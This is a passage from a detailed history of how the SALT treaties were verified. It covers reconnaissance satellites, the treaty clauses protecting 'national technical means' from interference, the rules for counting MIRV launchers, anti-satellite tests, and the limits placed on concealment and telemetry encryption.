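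The 81 percent figure is CORONA's share of the silos that the Americans found, not a value for p. It covers six CORONA missions and an unknown number of others, and it excludes any silo that every satellite missed. The CIA also prepared the memo to support a budget request, so it had a reason to present CORONA favourably.

A Soviet official thinking of cheating would have faced the same calculation without knowing p, the chance of detection. The US arms control agency made this point in a February 1978 report, which the Senate Foreign Relations Committee printed with its hearings. The agency wrote that an American analyst would consider a chance of detection slightly below 50 percent "low confidence," but a Soviet planner would probably see it as "high risk."

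The agency added that the chance of catching a cheat rises with the number of provisions he violates. For example, if each of five violations has a 40 percent chance of detection, the chance of detecting at least one is 1 − 0.6^5, or about 92 percent. This again assumes that the detections are independent, which seems reasonable if one violation would show up in photographs and another in telemetry, but much less so if the same cloud or factory roof hides all five.

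### Doubts among the people who ran the satellites

In October 1969, shortly before SALT began, the NRO worked out what it would need to monitor several possible agreements. It was planning four HEXAGON and four GAMBIT missions a year. In the worst case it would need six of each, which would cost an extra $96 million for HEXAGON and $48 million for GAMBIT. These figures were five-year averages and included backup launches, because the monitoring plan depended on every mission succeeding.

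The additional HEXAGON missions would photograph built-up areas twice every six months, in case the Soviet Union was hiding mobile launchers for missile defence there. The additional GAMBIT missions would photograph naval targets every two months. The NRO also wanted three to six small satellites a year, up from two, to record signals from Soviet missile-defence radars, for another $8 million to $28 million. Its estimates for two larger types of signals satellite are still secret.

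The NRO had an interest in saying it needed more satellites, and it had just seen how useful SALT could be in a budget fight. In the spring of 1969 the Nixon administration cancelled HEXAGON to save money. Roland Inlow, a CIA official, then wrote a series of papers showing that the American proposals for SALT relied on having HEXAGON's photographs. The administration restored HEXAGON and instead cancelled a project to build a crewed reconnaissance station in orbit.

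But the NRO's officers also complained that others had too much faith in their satellites, which would be odd if they only wanted a bigger budget. In January 1971 one of them wrote that the NRO's representative in the government's verification group needed to "temper the optimism" about what NRO systems could do. A month later the representative, Major Harold Coyle, reported that he was trying to moderate the "patent optimism" in draft studies. He wrote that other agencies had been speaking for the NRO, and that the NRO was not close enough to the discussions to correct them.

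The Joint Chiefs of Staff had been uneasy for longer. According to Perry, they argued in the spring of 1968 that relying on satellites alone would divert the satellites from other intelligence work. They also doubted that the United States would detect a violation early enough to respond.

The worst case did not happen. The NRO launched three HEXAGON satellites a year in 1972 and 1973, two a year in 1974 and 1975, and one a year after that. GAMBIT launches fell from four in 1972 to two in 1975. The Space Review attributes the decline to major improvements in the satellites, which let the NRO do the job with fewer of them. This fits Perry's expectation that HEXAGON would spend about 180 days a year in orbit from 1977. One part of the ABM Treaty was also fairly easy to monitor, because HEXAGON would photograph a third missile-defence site if the Soviet Union started building one.

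### The air-defence missile that might stop warheads

It was much harder to tell whether the Soviet Union was turning a permitted weapon into a forbidden one. The SA-5 was a surface-to-air missile designed to shoot down aircraft. CORONA had photographed its sites near Tallinn in the 1960s, and at first some of the missile's characteristics seemed consistent with missile defence. If the Soviet Union could upgrade the SA-5 to stop ballistic missiles, it would have a large defensive system that did not count towards the ABM Treaty's limits.

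Sayre Stevens, a CIA official who worked on the question, later wrote a classified article about it, "The SAM Upgrade Blues". By his account, the intelligence agencies had always believed the SA-5 was for shooting down aircraft and thought any plausible upgrade would be of very little use. "Defense technologists" outside the agencies kept raising the possibility. The CIA also studied the older SA-2 and concluded that it would be almost useless against ballistic missiles, but it knew less about the SA-5, which kept the argument going.

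American negotiators had been asking the Soviets about the SA-5 and getting evasive answers. In June 1970, when Stevens was at the American embassy in Austria during the talks, a Soviet official said that an upgrade would mean replacing virtually all of the system's components. The official had an obvious interest in saying so, but CIA analysts had been telling American officials the same thing for years, and Stevens thought the remark largely settled the matter.

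The negotiators still needed a rule for future missiles. The United States attached a unilateral statement to the ABM Treaty describing what it would treat as testing an air-defence system "in an ABM mode", such as using an air-defence launcher to fire an ABM missile or testing an air-defence radar together with an incoming warhead. The aim was to judge missiles by what the Soviet Union did at its test ranges, because no satellite could photograph what a missile was capable of.

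This worried Lew Allen, an Air Force general then in charge of several NRO satellite programs. In August 1972 he wrote that the statement obliged the United States to supply the necessary intelligence, and that it might be unable to do so. Soviet crews often fired air-defence missiles without telemetry, so the Americans could not complain if there was none to record. A photograph would probably not reveal the difference either. Allen thought a signals satellite, whose name is still secret, would have to collect the intelligence.

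### Why the treaties counted launchers

In *Breakout Part I*, another secret Rand report on verification, William Harris quoted the arms control agency's view that the number of launchers was easier to monitor than the type of warhead on them, and that the number of missile-defence complexes was easier to monitor than improvements to air defences.

Silos were already easier to count than missiles. SALT II, the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), kept the earlier ban on starting new silos and barred both countries from moving existing ones. It also tightened the limit on silo size, which mattered because a bigger silo can hold a bigger missile. SALT I had limited increases in a silo's dimensions to 10 to 15 percent. Making a silo 15 percent wider and 15 percent deeper would increase its volume by 52 percent (1.15^3 ≈ 1.52). SALT II limited the increase in volume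 to 32 percent, almost exactly the increase from widening a silo by 15 percent without deepening it (1.15^2 ≈ 1.32).

Mobile missiles were much harder to monitor. Perry wrote that in the late 1960s most officials assumed satellites could neither identify mobile launchers with certainty nor count them reliably. The SS-20 had too short a range to fall under the limits, but Perry noted that the Soviet Union could turn it into an intercontinental missile by adding a third stage.

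Harris thought that as the Soviet Union got better at hiding things, this way of choosing limits would tempt negotiators to restrict whatever they could still verify, even if it mattered less. For example, a warhead's accuracy could matter more to the balance of forces than one more silo, but photographs could not show it.

### The trouble with banning MIRV tests

MIRVs were the most important omission from SALT I. According to Perry, the United States refused to include them because it could not verify a limit with its own satellites and listening posts. Leaving them out was also convenient, since the United States was ahead, but the NRO's memos from October 1969 show that verification really was difficult.

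Nobody could count the warheads inside a closed silo, so the obvious approach was to ban MIRV tests. A country was unlikely to rely on a MIRV it had never flown. In a test, one rocket releases several objects in space, so the verification group discussed a ban on releasing multiple objects.

This would also have described American spy satellites. CORONA and GAMBIT each carried two film capsules, and HEXAGON was going to carry four. The capsules came down about a week apart, an interval the NRO could shorten but not lengthen.

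Allen, then a colonel, looked for a definition that would cover warheads but leave out film capsules. He considered the time and place of release, the object's weight, its rocket motor and its "beta", which measures how well a falling object keeps its speed in the air. Warheads usually have a high beta, while film capsules have a low one and slow down high in the atmosphere. But a country could test a MIRV system with objects of almost any weight and a wide range of betas. Allen concluded that none of these features was distinctive enough for a verifiable ban.

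If the negotiators had exempted satellites, a country could have put into orbit a device for releasing warheads and claimed that it was dropping film. An exemption for existing practices would not have worked either. Captain John Meceda, who followed the discussions for the NRO, pointed out that if a change in the number of capsules was grounds for a complaint, the Soviet Union could complain about the first HEXAGON.

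Meceda also argued that a test ban would restrain the United States more than the Soviet Union, because Congress would never pay for secret American tests and the Soviet government faced no similar check.

### How one test could count against a whole class

SALT II permitted MIRVs but limited the number of launchers for them, so neither country had to hide its MIRV tests. The negotiators could base a two-step counting rule on those tests.

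1. If a country had flight-tested a type of missile with two or more independently targetable warheads, every missile of that type counted as MIRVed, even if the country had also tested it with a single warhead.
2. If a country had developed and tested a type of launcher for firing a MIRVed missile, every launcher of that type counted as a MIRV launcher, apart from those used for tests and training.

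American analysts could therefore count MIRVed missiles without looking inside any silo. They had to sort silos into types, count each type, and know which types went with a missile that had been flight-tested with MIRVs. The rule could overstate the number of MIRVed missiles, but a country could not lower its count by promising that some of its silos held a simpler missile.

The Soviet fields at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, in Ukraine, were the hardest case for this rule. They originally held shorter-range missiles, but in 1969 and 1970 American satellites showed the Soviet Union adding silos there for the SS-11, which did not carry MIRVs. The CIA's *Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Attack* listed 120 SS-11 launchers at the two fields in October 1972. The CIA thought they might be for use against Europe, but counted them as intercontinental because the missiles could reach the United States.

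By the autumn of 1976 the two fields had 180 launchers, all of which looked like the type used for the SS-19, a MIRVed missile. Fred Iklé, director of the US arms control agency, explained in *SALT MIRV Verification*, a memo to Kissinger, that some silos contained SS-11s and others SS-19s. The United States had no hard evidence of how many there were of each.

| Derazhnya and Pervomaysk | Launchers | Missiles |
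|---|---|---|
| CIA estimate, October 1972 | 120 | SS-11 |
| Iklé, autumn 1976 | 180 | SS-11 and SS-19, proportions unknown |
| SALT II, 1979 | all | all count as MIRVed |

In response to detailed American questions about the missile fields at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, the Soviet delegation agreed to count every SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 launcher as MIRVed except those at the two fields, which it wanted to treat as a special case. It said that more of the launchers there held missiles without MIRVs than with them, but it gave no numbers, in keeping with the Soviet habit of avoiding figures for existing forces.

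If the statement was true, at least 91 of the 180 silos held missiles without MIRVs. The number may have been about 120, if the original 120 silos still held SS-11s and the 60 added since 1972 held SS-19s. That arrangement is consistent with what the Soviets said, but Iklé's memo does not confirm it.

The treaty dropped the special case. It counts all ICBM launchers in the two areas as MIRVed, because the Soviet Union had built silos there that satellites could not tell apart. If there were still 180 of these launchers, they used up 22 percent of the 820 MIRVed ICBM launchers the Soviet Union was allowed. If 120 of them still held SS-11s, the Soviet Union was using 120 places under that limit for missiles without MIRVs.

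To stop this from happening again, the treaty required any silo or submarine that a country built or substantially altered after the treaty took effect to show from the outside whether it was for MIRVed missiles. The requirement did not cover construction programs already under way.

The rule did not settle how many warheads a MIRVed missile carried. Senator John Glenn raised this with Cyrus Vance at the closed hearing in November 1977. Glenn said a country could build a missile with room for 50 or 75 small warheads but release only four or five in a test, and American observers would have no idea about the rest. Vance answered that a country would be taking a terrible risk by relying on a system it had not fully tested. That is a reasonable argument about what a cautious government would do, but an analyst could not use it to work out how many warheads a missile can hold.

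### Making aircraft look different

Bombers raised a similar problem, because two aircraft of the same basic design could do different jobs. The treaty counted an aircraft by its type unless it had "functionally related observable differences", the negotiators' term for visible features showing that it could not perform the mission in question. Removing the bomb bay doors and sealing the opening would be closer to what the rule required than repainting the aircraft. Painting a tanker a different colour would not be enough, because a country could paint a bomber the same way.

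The Soviet Union used 31 Myasishchev aircraft as tankers to refuel other planes. The treaty classed this type of aircraft as a heavy bomber, and the Soviet Union promised to give the tankers such differences within six months of it taking effect. The negotiators agreed to exempt the Tupolev-142, an anti-submarine aircraft, in its existing form.

They applied a looser test to heavy bombers already in service, such as the B-52, when deciding which ones counted as carriers of long-range cruise missiles. To avoid being counted, a bomber only had to look different from those that carried the missiles, even if the difference did not prove that it was incapable of carrying them. Glenn had asked Vance about this too, since a bomber with cruise missiles could look the same as one without. The government deleted most of Vance's answer from the published transcript.

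Cruise missiles themselves were the weakest part of the scheme. These are small, pilotless aircraft that fly to a target. The treaty treated air-launched ones differently if they could travel more than 600 kilometres. If a country tested one missile beyond that distance, every missile of the same type counted as long-range. But Perry had warned that a cruise missile's size was a poor guide to its range, and that a larger fuel section could double that range. He also thought a country could test such a missile adequately without flying it to its full range.

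## How the treaties protected satellites from interference

American analysts could count Soviet silos only as long as the Soviet Union left American satellites alone. Soviet writers had once called those satellites illegal, and by 1970 the Soviet Union was testing a weapon that could destroy them. In both SALT I agreements, each country promised not to interfere with the other's "national technical means", a term that included satellites, though neither text contains the word "satellite".

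### Why the Soviet Union stopped objecting

In May 1960 a Soviet missile shot down an American U-2 spy plane over the Urals, and for the next few years Soviet diplomats treated spying from orbit as much the same offence. In June 1962 they asked a United Nations committee to declare satellite spying incompatible with mankind's purposes in space. They had dropped the demand by the end of 1963, and the General Assembly's declaration on space law that December did not mention spying.

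By then the Soviet Union had spy satellites of its own. The first successful one had already flown in April 1962, two months before the UN proposal, but the Soviet Union did not yet have a reliable service. By 1964 such flights were routine. Khrushchev told a visiting former senator, William Benton, that he had photographs of American bases taken from space and could show them to President Johnson.

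Moscow also could not easily object to satellites on legal grounds. Every country controls the airspace above it, but the Soviet Union had sent Sputnik, the first satellite, over dozens of countries in 1957 without asking their permission. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which both superpowers signed, left space free for all states to use and did not restrict what they could photograph from there.

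During SALT, the Soviet Union began to want protection for satellites. According to American records quoted in The Space Review, the Soviet position in informal talks at the end of 1970 showed a "desire to protect their own satellite capability". Soviet officials could read the number of American silos in a published booklet, but they needed satellites to check the figure.

Tolerating American satellites was also less of a sacrifice for Moscow than disclosing its own force figures or admitting inspectors. If it wanted limits on American weapons, it had to let the Americans count Soviet ones from orbit. This is an inference, but it fits Khrushchev's suggestion in 1963 that satellites could replace inspectors.

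The Soviets accepted monitoring with a reservation. Perry wrote that in 1970 they made it plain they would distinguish permissible "national means" from espionage, and informally gave the U-2 as an example of espionage. They never explained whether they objected to an aircraft in their airspace or to the detail in its photographs, and the American delegation, he wrote, "did not inquire too closely". If they objected to the detail, they already had grounds for complaint, because GAMBIT satellites had been taking pictures of roughly U-2 quality since 1963. Perry thought the Soviets might have underrated the American satellites and could later decide that some of them were espionage devices.

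### Where the phrase "national technical means" first appears

Perry also wrote that the phrase "existing means of detection" entered the test-ban talks in 1961 and became "national technical means" in the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963. But the phrase "national technical means" does not appear in the treaty, which has no article on verification. The full text in the National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty (1963)* has five articles, which cover the ban, amendments, signature, withdrawal and the treaty's languages.

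The three governments that negotiated the test ban still had to verify compliance. The United States used Vela satellites, which could detect the flash of a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere or in space. The Space Review calls them in effect the first satellites used to verify a treaty. Perry may have read the 1972 wording back into a practice that began in 1963.

American officials preparing for SALT in 1968 and 1969 usually wrote "national means of verification". The two delegations then settled on "national technical means" by tacit agreement, according to the National Reconnaissance Office's *Talking Notes for NSAM 156 Committee Working Group Meeting*, written before the SALT agreements were signed. The phrase appears in Article XII of the ABM Treaty and Article V of the Interim Agreement, both signed on 26 May 1972. It was unfamiliar enough that the State Department wrote "national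 and technical means" when explaining the ABM Treaty to Nixon.

### The promise, phrase by phrase

The University of Minnesota Human Rights Library's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* (1972) reproduces the three paragraphs of Article XII. The first two protect the satellites, though almost every phrase in them leaves some question unresolved. The third restricts deliberate concealment.

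The first paragraph begins "For the purpose of providing assurance of compliance with the provisions of this Treaty", so the protection depended on what a country was using its equipment for. It covered a satellite used to look for missile-defence sites, but probably not a navigation satellite. On a single mission, a HEXAGON satellite might photograph a missile-defence site, a tank factory and the Chinese border. Nobody could blind the camera to the tank factory alone, so in practice the promise protected all of the satellite's work.

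The treaty also provides that each country "shall use" its technical means, rather than "may use" them, so both countries were required to watch each other with whatever technical equipment they had. Brezhnev signed it twelve years after a Soviet journal called satellite spying unlawful.

"National" meant that each country would do its own checking, without an international agency. "Technical" ruled out human spies but little else. The phrase covered more than satellites. In one of the agreed statements attached to the treaty, both countries promised not to build very powerful phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically, because such radars could guide missile defences. The Federation of American Scientists' *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements Regarding the Treaty* (1972) lists exceptions to that promise, including radars that track objects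 in space and radars "for use as national technical means of verification".

The phrase "at its disposal" did not limit how good a country's satellites could be. Either country could launch a better camera without the other's permission, and neither had to share its pictures.

The paragraph ends by requiring each country to use these means "in a manner consistent with generally recognized principles of international law", but the negotiators did not list the principles. A U-2 flight over Siberia would clearly fail this test because it would violate Soviet airspace, while an American ship recording telemetry in international waters would clearly pass. Photography from orbit probably passed too, because both countries had practised it for a decade and no treaty forbade it, though none expressly allowed it. Listening posts in other countries were harder to classify. The United States had some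 near the Soviet border, in countries that had agreed to host them, and a Soviet lawyer could question whether a station in another country was a "national" means.

In the second paragraph, each country promises not to interfere with the other's technical means "operating in accordance with paragraph 1 of this Article". Because paragraph 1 contains the condition about international law, the promise did not cover equipment that broke that law. No court was responsible for deciding which equipment was lawful. A government that wanted to jam a satellite could first declare it illegal, and its opponent could only argue or threaten to leave the treaty.

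The treaty also does not define "interfere". Shooting down a satellite would clearly count, as would deliberately dazzling its camera with a laser. The drafters expected some interference to be accidental, and Article XIII sent questions of "unintended interference" to the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC), the joint body in which the two countries discussed compliance in private. If an American satellite stopped working over the Soviet Union, the United States could therefore ask what had happened without accusing anyone.

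Article V of the Interim Agreement repeats all three paragraphs, with "Interim Agreement" in place of "Treaty" (Aerospace Corporation, *Interim Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of*, 2021). The repetition was useful because each clause protected equipment only when it was used to check that clause's own agreement, and a satellite counting submarines was checking the Interim Agreement. That agreement expired in October 1977, leaving the ABM Treaty's clause as the only binding one in SALT. The change made little practical difference because the same satellites checked both agreements.

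### The statement the Americans decided not to make

The American government noticed the weakness in the first paragraph before it signed the treaty, and planned to put an "interpretive statement" on the negotiating record. *A Relevant Issue for SALT VII, Helsinki* (1972), by Major Harold Coyle of the National Reconnaissance Office, gives the wording. The statement repeated the paragraph's promise and added that it would not require changes from "current operating practices and procedures" in using national technical means. The treaty's paragraph on concealment already had a similar exemption for existing construction practices, and the Americans wanted one for their satellites and listening posts.

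Working-level Soviet officials first agreed to stay silent when the Americans read the statement aloud. On 2 February 1972 they changed their minds. If the Americans made the statement, the Soviets would reply that Article XII was adequate as it stood, that countries should use their technical means lawfully, and that the United States needed no clarification if it was doing so.

The Americans wanted Moscow to accept that their current practices were legal. Moscow's reply would have been hard to dispute but of no use to them, because it left open whether those practices were legal.

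| American agency | Position after 2 February 1972 |
|---|---|
| Joint Chiefs of Staff | Get an agreed statement that current practices are legal; a unilateral one would do if the Soviets stay silent |
| Office of the Secretary of Defense | State formally for the record that current practices are legal |
| Arms control agency, State Department, CIA | Make no formal statement; if there is one, apply it to both agreements |

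The disagreement was part of a wider one about how formal the interpretations of the SALT texts should be. Odeen and Sonnenfeldt (1972) told Kissinger in *SALT -- Verification Panel Meeting, 9 February* that the defence officials and the Joint Chiefs wanted both sides to initial the interpretations, while others thought reading them out at a meeting was enough. The two aides recommended a paper on the draft language to "smoke out" problems before anyone had to sign. The arms control agency suspected that other agencies would use such a paper to reopen old arguments.

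Coyle reported on 16 March that the decision would come within days. He noted speculation that, without a statement, the Soviets might one day challenge American satellites or ground stations in third countries. A week later Nixon approved the delegation's instructions, in the Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Memorandum 158*. Under an annex, the delegation "should not make the proposed statement on operation of national means of verification". The statements published with the agreements deal with silo dimensions, test ranges and radars, but not the legality of satellites.

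The annex gives no reason for the decision, but there are good arguments for it. A statement followed by the Soviet reply would have left a Soviet reservation on the record, which is worse than having no statement at all. The statement would also have protected only "current" practices, and American practices were about to change. In December 1976 the United States launched the first KH-11, a satellite that sent its pictures to the ground by radio instead of dropping film. Without a statement about current practices, the Soviet Union had one less argument for treating the KH-11 differently from CORONA.

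### Satellites that nobody could mention

The negotiators avoided the word "satellite" largely because the United States did not officially acknowledge having spy satellites. Their existence, which American officials called the "fact of" satellite reconnaissance, was classified.

The rule did little to keep the secret from Moscow. In May 1969 a committee preparing for the talks authorised the American delegation to tell the Soviets that national means of verification included "information-gathering satellites", but not how well the satellites worked. American newspapers wrote about the satellites freely, and in 1967 President Johnson had told an audience in Nashville that the knowledge gained from space photography was worth ten times what the whole space programme had cost.

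The policy had more to do with avoiding a public quarrel. The same committee concluded that satellites were the only feasible way to monitor a strategic arms agreement, and that avoiding a confrontation over them was still sound policy. As long as Washington did not boast about photographing Soviet bases, Moscow did not have to object in public, and neither did the many other countries under the same orbits.

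Secrecy also restricted what American diplomats could say about Soviet weapons. In July 1969 the Director of Central Intelligence instructed the delegation to let the Soviets lead any discussion of Soviet weapons, and to mention only intelligence that Moscow certainly knew the Americans had, such as photographs of parades. This approach depended on Soviet delegates talking about their own weapons, which they mostly would not do.

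Some officials wanted to end the secrecy. In September 1968 the State Department and the arms control agency drafted a paper that argued for disclosure, beginning with a lower classification for the fact that the United States used reconnaissance satellites. The NRO, the CIA and the Pentagon defeated the idea. According to its notes, the NRO wanted the coming Senate debate to draw as little attention to its satellites as possible, and it wanted key members of Congress to discuss them quietly and keep the press out.

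In May 1969 NASA proposed a way around the problem. Its administrator, Thomas Paine, sent the Secretaries of State and Defense, the CIA and the arms control agency a top-secret paper on building "an open satellite system" solely to verify an arms agreement. Neither country would have to reveal its secret satellites. If a secret satellite found a violation, the United States could challenge the Soviets with pictures from the open system.

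The administration did not accept the proposal. When NASA later asked to raise it again, the NRO wrote in its notes that the idea had once had merit but that an early agreement would leave too little time to develop the satellite. The NRO probably had other objections too, because elsewhere in the same notes it opposed a "white" satellite outright. The United States therefore went into SALT with evidence that it could not easily show to its own citizens, let alone to other governments.

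Secrecy about the satellites became a political problem when Carter needed the Senate's support for SALT II. Senators had to believe that the United States could verify the treaty, and officials could hardly persuade them in public by talking about "technical means". On 1 October 1978, in a speech at the Kennedy Space Center, Carter said that photographic reconnaissance satellites had become an important stabilising factor in world affairs because they monitored arms control agreements, but he acknowledged little else. The government kept the existence of the National Reconnaissance Office secret until 1992.

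### Anti-satellite weapons before and after the promise

The Soviet weapon was a satellite that entered an orbit close to its target's, approached within a few hours, and exploded in a cloud of fragments. The Soviet Union first tested it against a target in 1968. The United States had a cruder system of nuclear-armed rockets, which stood ready on Johnston Island in the Pacific from 1964. The rockets were hard to use because a nuclear explosion in space could damage friendly satellites as well as hostile ones.

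In October 1970, during the SALT talks, the Soviet Union tested its anti-satellite weapon again, using the satellites Cosmos 373, 374 and 375. The next month, a rocket malfunction left an American missile-warning satellite in the wrong orbit. French press reports suggested that someone had interfered with an American satellite, and NATO governments began to worry that a SALT agreement might not include a promise of non-interference. The NRO had no sign that anything had happened to its satellites. It was more alarmed that diplomats were discussing them in an international forum, and asked the CIA to remind State Department officials of the secrecy rules.

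Senior American officials had not decided on a promise not to interfere either. The Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Verification Panel Meeting* records that the panel, which oversaw SALT policy, sent "non-interference with national means of detection" to a lower-level group for further study.

The last anti-satellite test in the first Soviet series took place in December 1971, five months before the signing in Moscow. The next came in February 1976. The Soviet Union may have paused to help the SALT talks, but it evidently did not think the treaties prohibited testing, since it resumed while both were in force.

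The wording supports the Soviet position. Each country promised not to interfere with the technical means "of the other Party", and the Soviet Union fired at its own targets. The drafters also knew how to ban a weapon before it was used. In Article V of the ABM Treaty, each country undertakes "not to develop, test, or deploy" missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile platforms on land. Article XII uses only the verb "interfere". A government could therefore build an anti-satellite weapon, test it and keep it ready without breaking the promise, as long as it never used the weapon on a protected satellite.

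The American government read the clause the same way. The Carter administration told the Senate in early 1978, in a written account of SALT compliance, that the agreements did not prohibit developing anti-satellite weapons, only using them against American monitoring satellites, and that the Soviets had not done so. Washington had its own reason to prefer this reading, because Ford had ordered work on a new American anti-satellite weapon in January 1977, in his last days in office.

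The practical objection to this reading is that a country relying on satellites to detect a secret build-up will worry if its opponent can destroy them in an afternoon, whatever the opponent has promised. The two governments evidently thought Article XII was not enough, and they held three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, which ended without an agreement. The Soviet Union paused its anti-satellite tests during the talks, resumed them in 1980 and stopped in 1982. In September 1985 an American fighter launched a missile that destroyed an old American scientific satellite. The ABM Treaty's promise was in force throughout, and both countries' photographic satellites kept working.

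That record does not prove that the clause restrained anyone, because each side could have retaliated against the other's satellites, and a peacetime attack might have looked like the start of a war. The clause probably helped most against minor interference, such as a few minutes of jamming or dazzling, where a government might otherwise have hoped to avoid a serious response.

### The pipeline fires of 1975

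In the autumn of 1975, intense infrared light from the western Soviet Union repeatedly struck the sensors of American early-warning satellites, which detect the heat of missile launches. In December the magazine Aviation Week reported that the Soviet Union might be blinding the satellites with lasers. If so, it could have been breaking both SALT I agreements.

The Pentagon said the cause was fires from ruptured natural gas pipelines. Burning gas gives off a lot of infrared light, which these sensors were built to detect. The 1978 account of compliance gave the same explanation and added that the fires had not affected the United States' ability to monitor the agreements.

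The Ford administration wanted to save SALT, so its critics in Washington had reason to question its explanation. But covering up an attack on the American missile-warning system would also have been a large risk for the administration. Other satellites can detect a large fire, including ones that photograph in ordinary light, so analysts could look for flames and damaged pipelines at the source of the glare. If they had instead found an intact pipeline and a large new building at a weapons laboratory, they would have had evidence of an attack.

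Even if the source had been a laser, the legal position would have been uncertain. Article XII protected equipment used to check compliance with the treaty, and The Space Review describes the American early-warning satellites of the period as "of very limited utility for treaty monitoring". The Accidents Agreement of September 1971 fitted the case better. In it, the two countries had promised to notify each other immediately of signs of interference with their missile-warning systems if the interference could create a risk of nuclear war.

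### What became of the clause

SALT II repeated the promise. In the text published by the American Presidency Project, the first two paragraphs of Article XV are the same as those of Article XII of the ABM Treaty. SALT II also widened the SCC's work slightly. Besides unintended interference, the SCC could now discuss cases in which one country had unintentionally made the other's monitoring harder, for example by putting up a roof for some ordinary reason.

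Later treaties kept the clause even after the Soviet Union had accepted inspectors. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a class of land-based missiles and let each side visit the other's missile sites. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 and New START of 2010 also combined inspections with a promise not to interfere with technical means. Governments still needed satellites to find buildings that the other side had not declared, because inspectors visited agreed buildings on agreed days.

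In 2010, while the Senate was considering New START, Michael Krepon of the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, listed the agreements that contained the clause and warned that satellites were losing legal protection as treaties lapsed. He wrote that if the Senate rejected New START, the protection would depend on a 1974 treaty that either side could end at five-year intervals and on two others that Moscow might leave.

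| Agreement | Article with the promise | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Agreement, 1972 | V | Expired in October 1977 |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | XII | The United States left in June 2002 |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty, 1974 | II | In force since December 1990 |
| SALT II, 1979 | XV | Never entered into force |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | XII | The United States left in August 2019 |
| Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty, 1990 | XV | Russia left in November 2023 |
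| START, 1991 | IX | Expired in December 2009 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, 1996 | IV | Never entered into force |
| New START, 2010 | X | Expired on 5 February 2026 |

The longest-lasting SALT promise not to interfere with satellites was in the ABM Treaty, and it ended because of a dispute over missile defences. President George W. Bush wanted to build defences that the treaty prohibited, and according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* he gave formal notice of withdrawal on 13 December 2001. The treaty's protection for satellites lapsed six months later, along with its limits on interceptors. The promise still applied to the two countries under START and the INF Treaty, which remained in force.

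The Senate approved New START in December 2010. The treaty allowed a single extension of up to five years, which the two governments used in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired three years later. Krepon's two other treaties had already ended, so only the 1974 treaty remained.

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty limits underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons and repeats the 1972 promise of non-interference in nearly the same words. It renews automatically every five years unless one side gives six months' notice. Neither government announced such notice before the renewal date in December 2025, so the United States and Russia are still bound by the promise. A companion treaty on nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, signed in 1976, also contains it, and neither side can end that treaty while the test limit remains in force.

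The surviving promise not to interfere, in the 1974 treaty, covers technical means that are checking the size of nuclear tests. Seismic stations do most of this checking, but satellites also photograph the test sites, and the same satellites photograph missile silos. An American lawyer could argue that blinding a satellite over a Russian silo field breaks the treaty, because the damaged camera can no longer watch the test site on Novaya Zemlya. A Russian lawyer could answer that the treaty protected the satellite only while it was looking at Novaya Zemlya. The two governments have never had to settle this in public.

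More general rules still apply. Under the Outer Space Treaty, a country must consult others before any space activity that it has reason to believe could harmfully interfere with theirs. The Accidents Agreement of 1971 has no end date. Destroying another country's satellite could count as a use of force under the United Nations Charter, though dazzling it for a few seconds probably would not. None of these rules mentions checking arms agreements.

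China has never been bound by any of the promises in the table. It signed the 1996 test ban, which isn't in force, and was not a party to the others. In January 2007 it destroyed one of its own weather satellites with a missile. Russia did the same to an old Soviet satellite in November 2021, while New START was in force. The American government condemned the Russian test for the debris it scattered but did not accuse Russia of interfering with technical means.

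## How concealment was limited and suspected violations were raised

The promise not to interfere with satellites did not stop a country from putting a roof over a silo. In the third paragraph of Article XII of the ABM Treaty, which the Interim Agreement repeats, each country therefore undertook not to use "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification by national technical means". The paragraph did not require either country to change "current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices".

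### What a country could still hide

SALT banned concealment only if it was deliberate and made it harder to check compliance with the treaty. A camouflaged tank factory was allowed, because SALT didn't limit tanks. A shed that kept snow off wet concrete was a harder case, because the builders might not have meant to hide anything, but a satellite still couldn't see through the shed.

Because of the exception for current practices, neither country had to rearrange its shipyards or missile fields. The Soviet Union, for example, could go on building missile submarines in covered halls. But the exception also let a country that hid more in 1972 keep hiding more. Neither government gave the other a list of its practices when it signed, so anyone who later complained about a new cover needed old photographs to show that it was new.

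Soviet concealment of strategic weapons programs increased substantially during 1974. A State Department report of July 1979, reprinted in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), concluded that this concealment had not prevented the United States from checking compliance with the agreements, but might have if it had kept growing. The Americans told the Soviets of their concern, and by early 1975 American analysts no longer saw concealment expanding.

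### Codes in missile tests

Telemetry was harder to regulate than roofs because a missile's designers need the data and have ordinary military reasons to keep it from foreigners. Robinson (1979) reported in *Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass*, an Aviation Week article, that a missile sent about 50 channels of data during a test, and that the Soviet Union encrypted some of them with a nearly unbreakable code. One official worried especially about losing the data on fuel flow. Without it, the Americans would struggle to work out the missile's range, launch-weight and throw-weight, which is the weight of the warheads and the equipment that releases them.

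Fuel flow matters because an analyst can use it to weigh a missile in flight. An engine's thrust is roughly the mass of fuel it burns each second multiplied by the speed of its exhaust. Dividing the thrust by the acceleration it produces gives the missile's mass:

mass = (fuel flow × exhaust speed) / acceleration

Suppose an engine burns 400 kilograms of propellant a second and its exhaust leaves at 3,000 metres a second, giving a thrust of 1.2 million newtons. If this accelerates the missile at 30 metres per second squared, leaving gravity aside, the missile weighs 40 tonnes at that moment. An analyst who makes this calculation just before the last main stage shuts down, and subtracts the weight of the empty stage, has an estimate of the throw-weight. Radar can measure the acceleration from outside, but that alone doesn't give the weight, because a missile half as heavy with half the thrust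 would accelerate in the same way.

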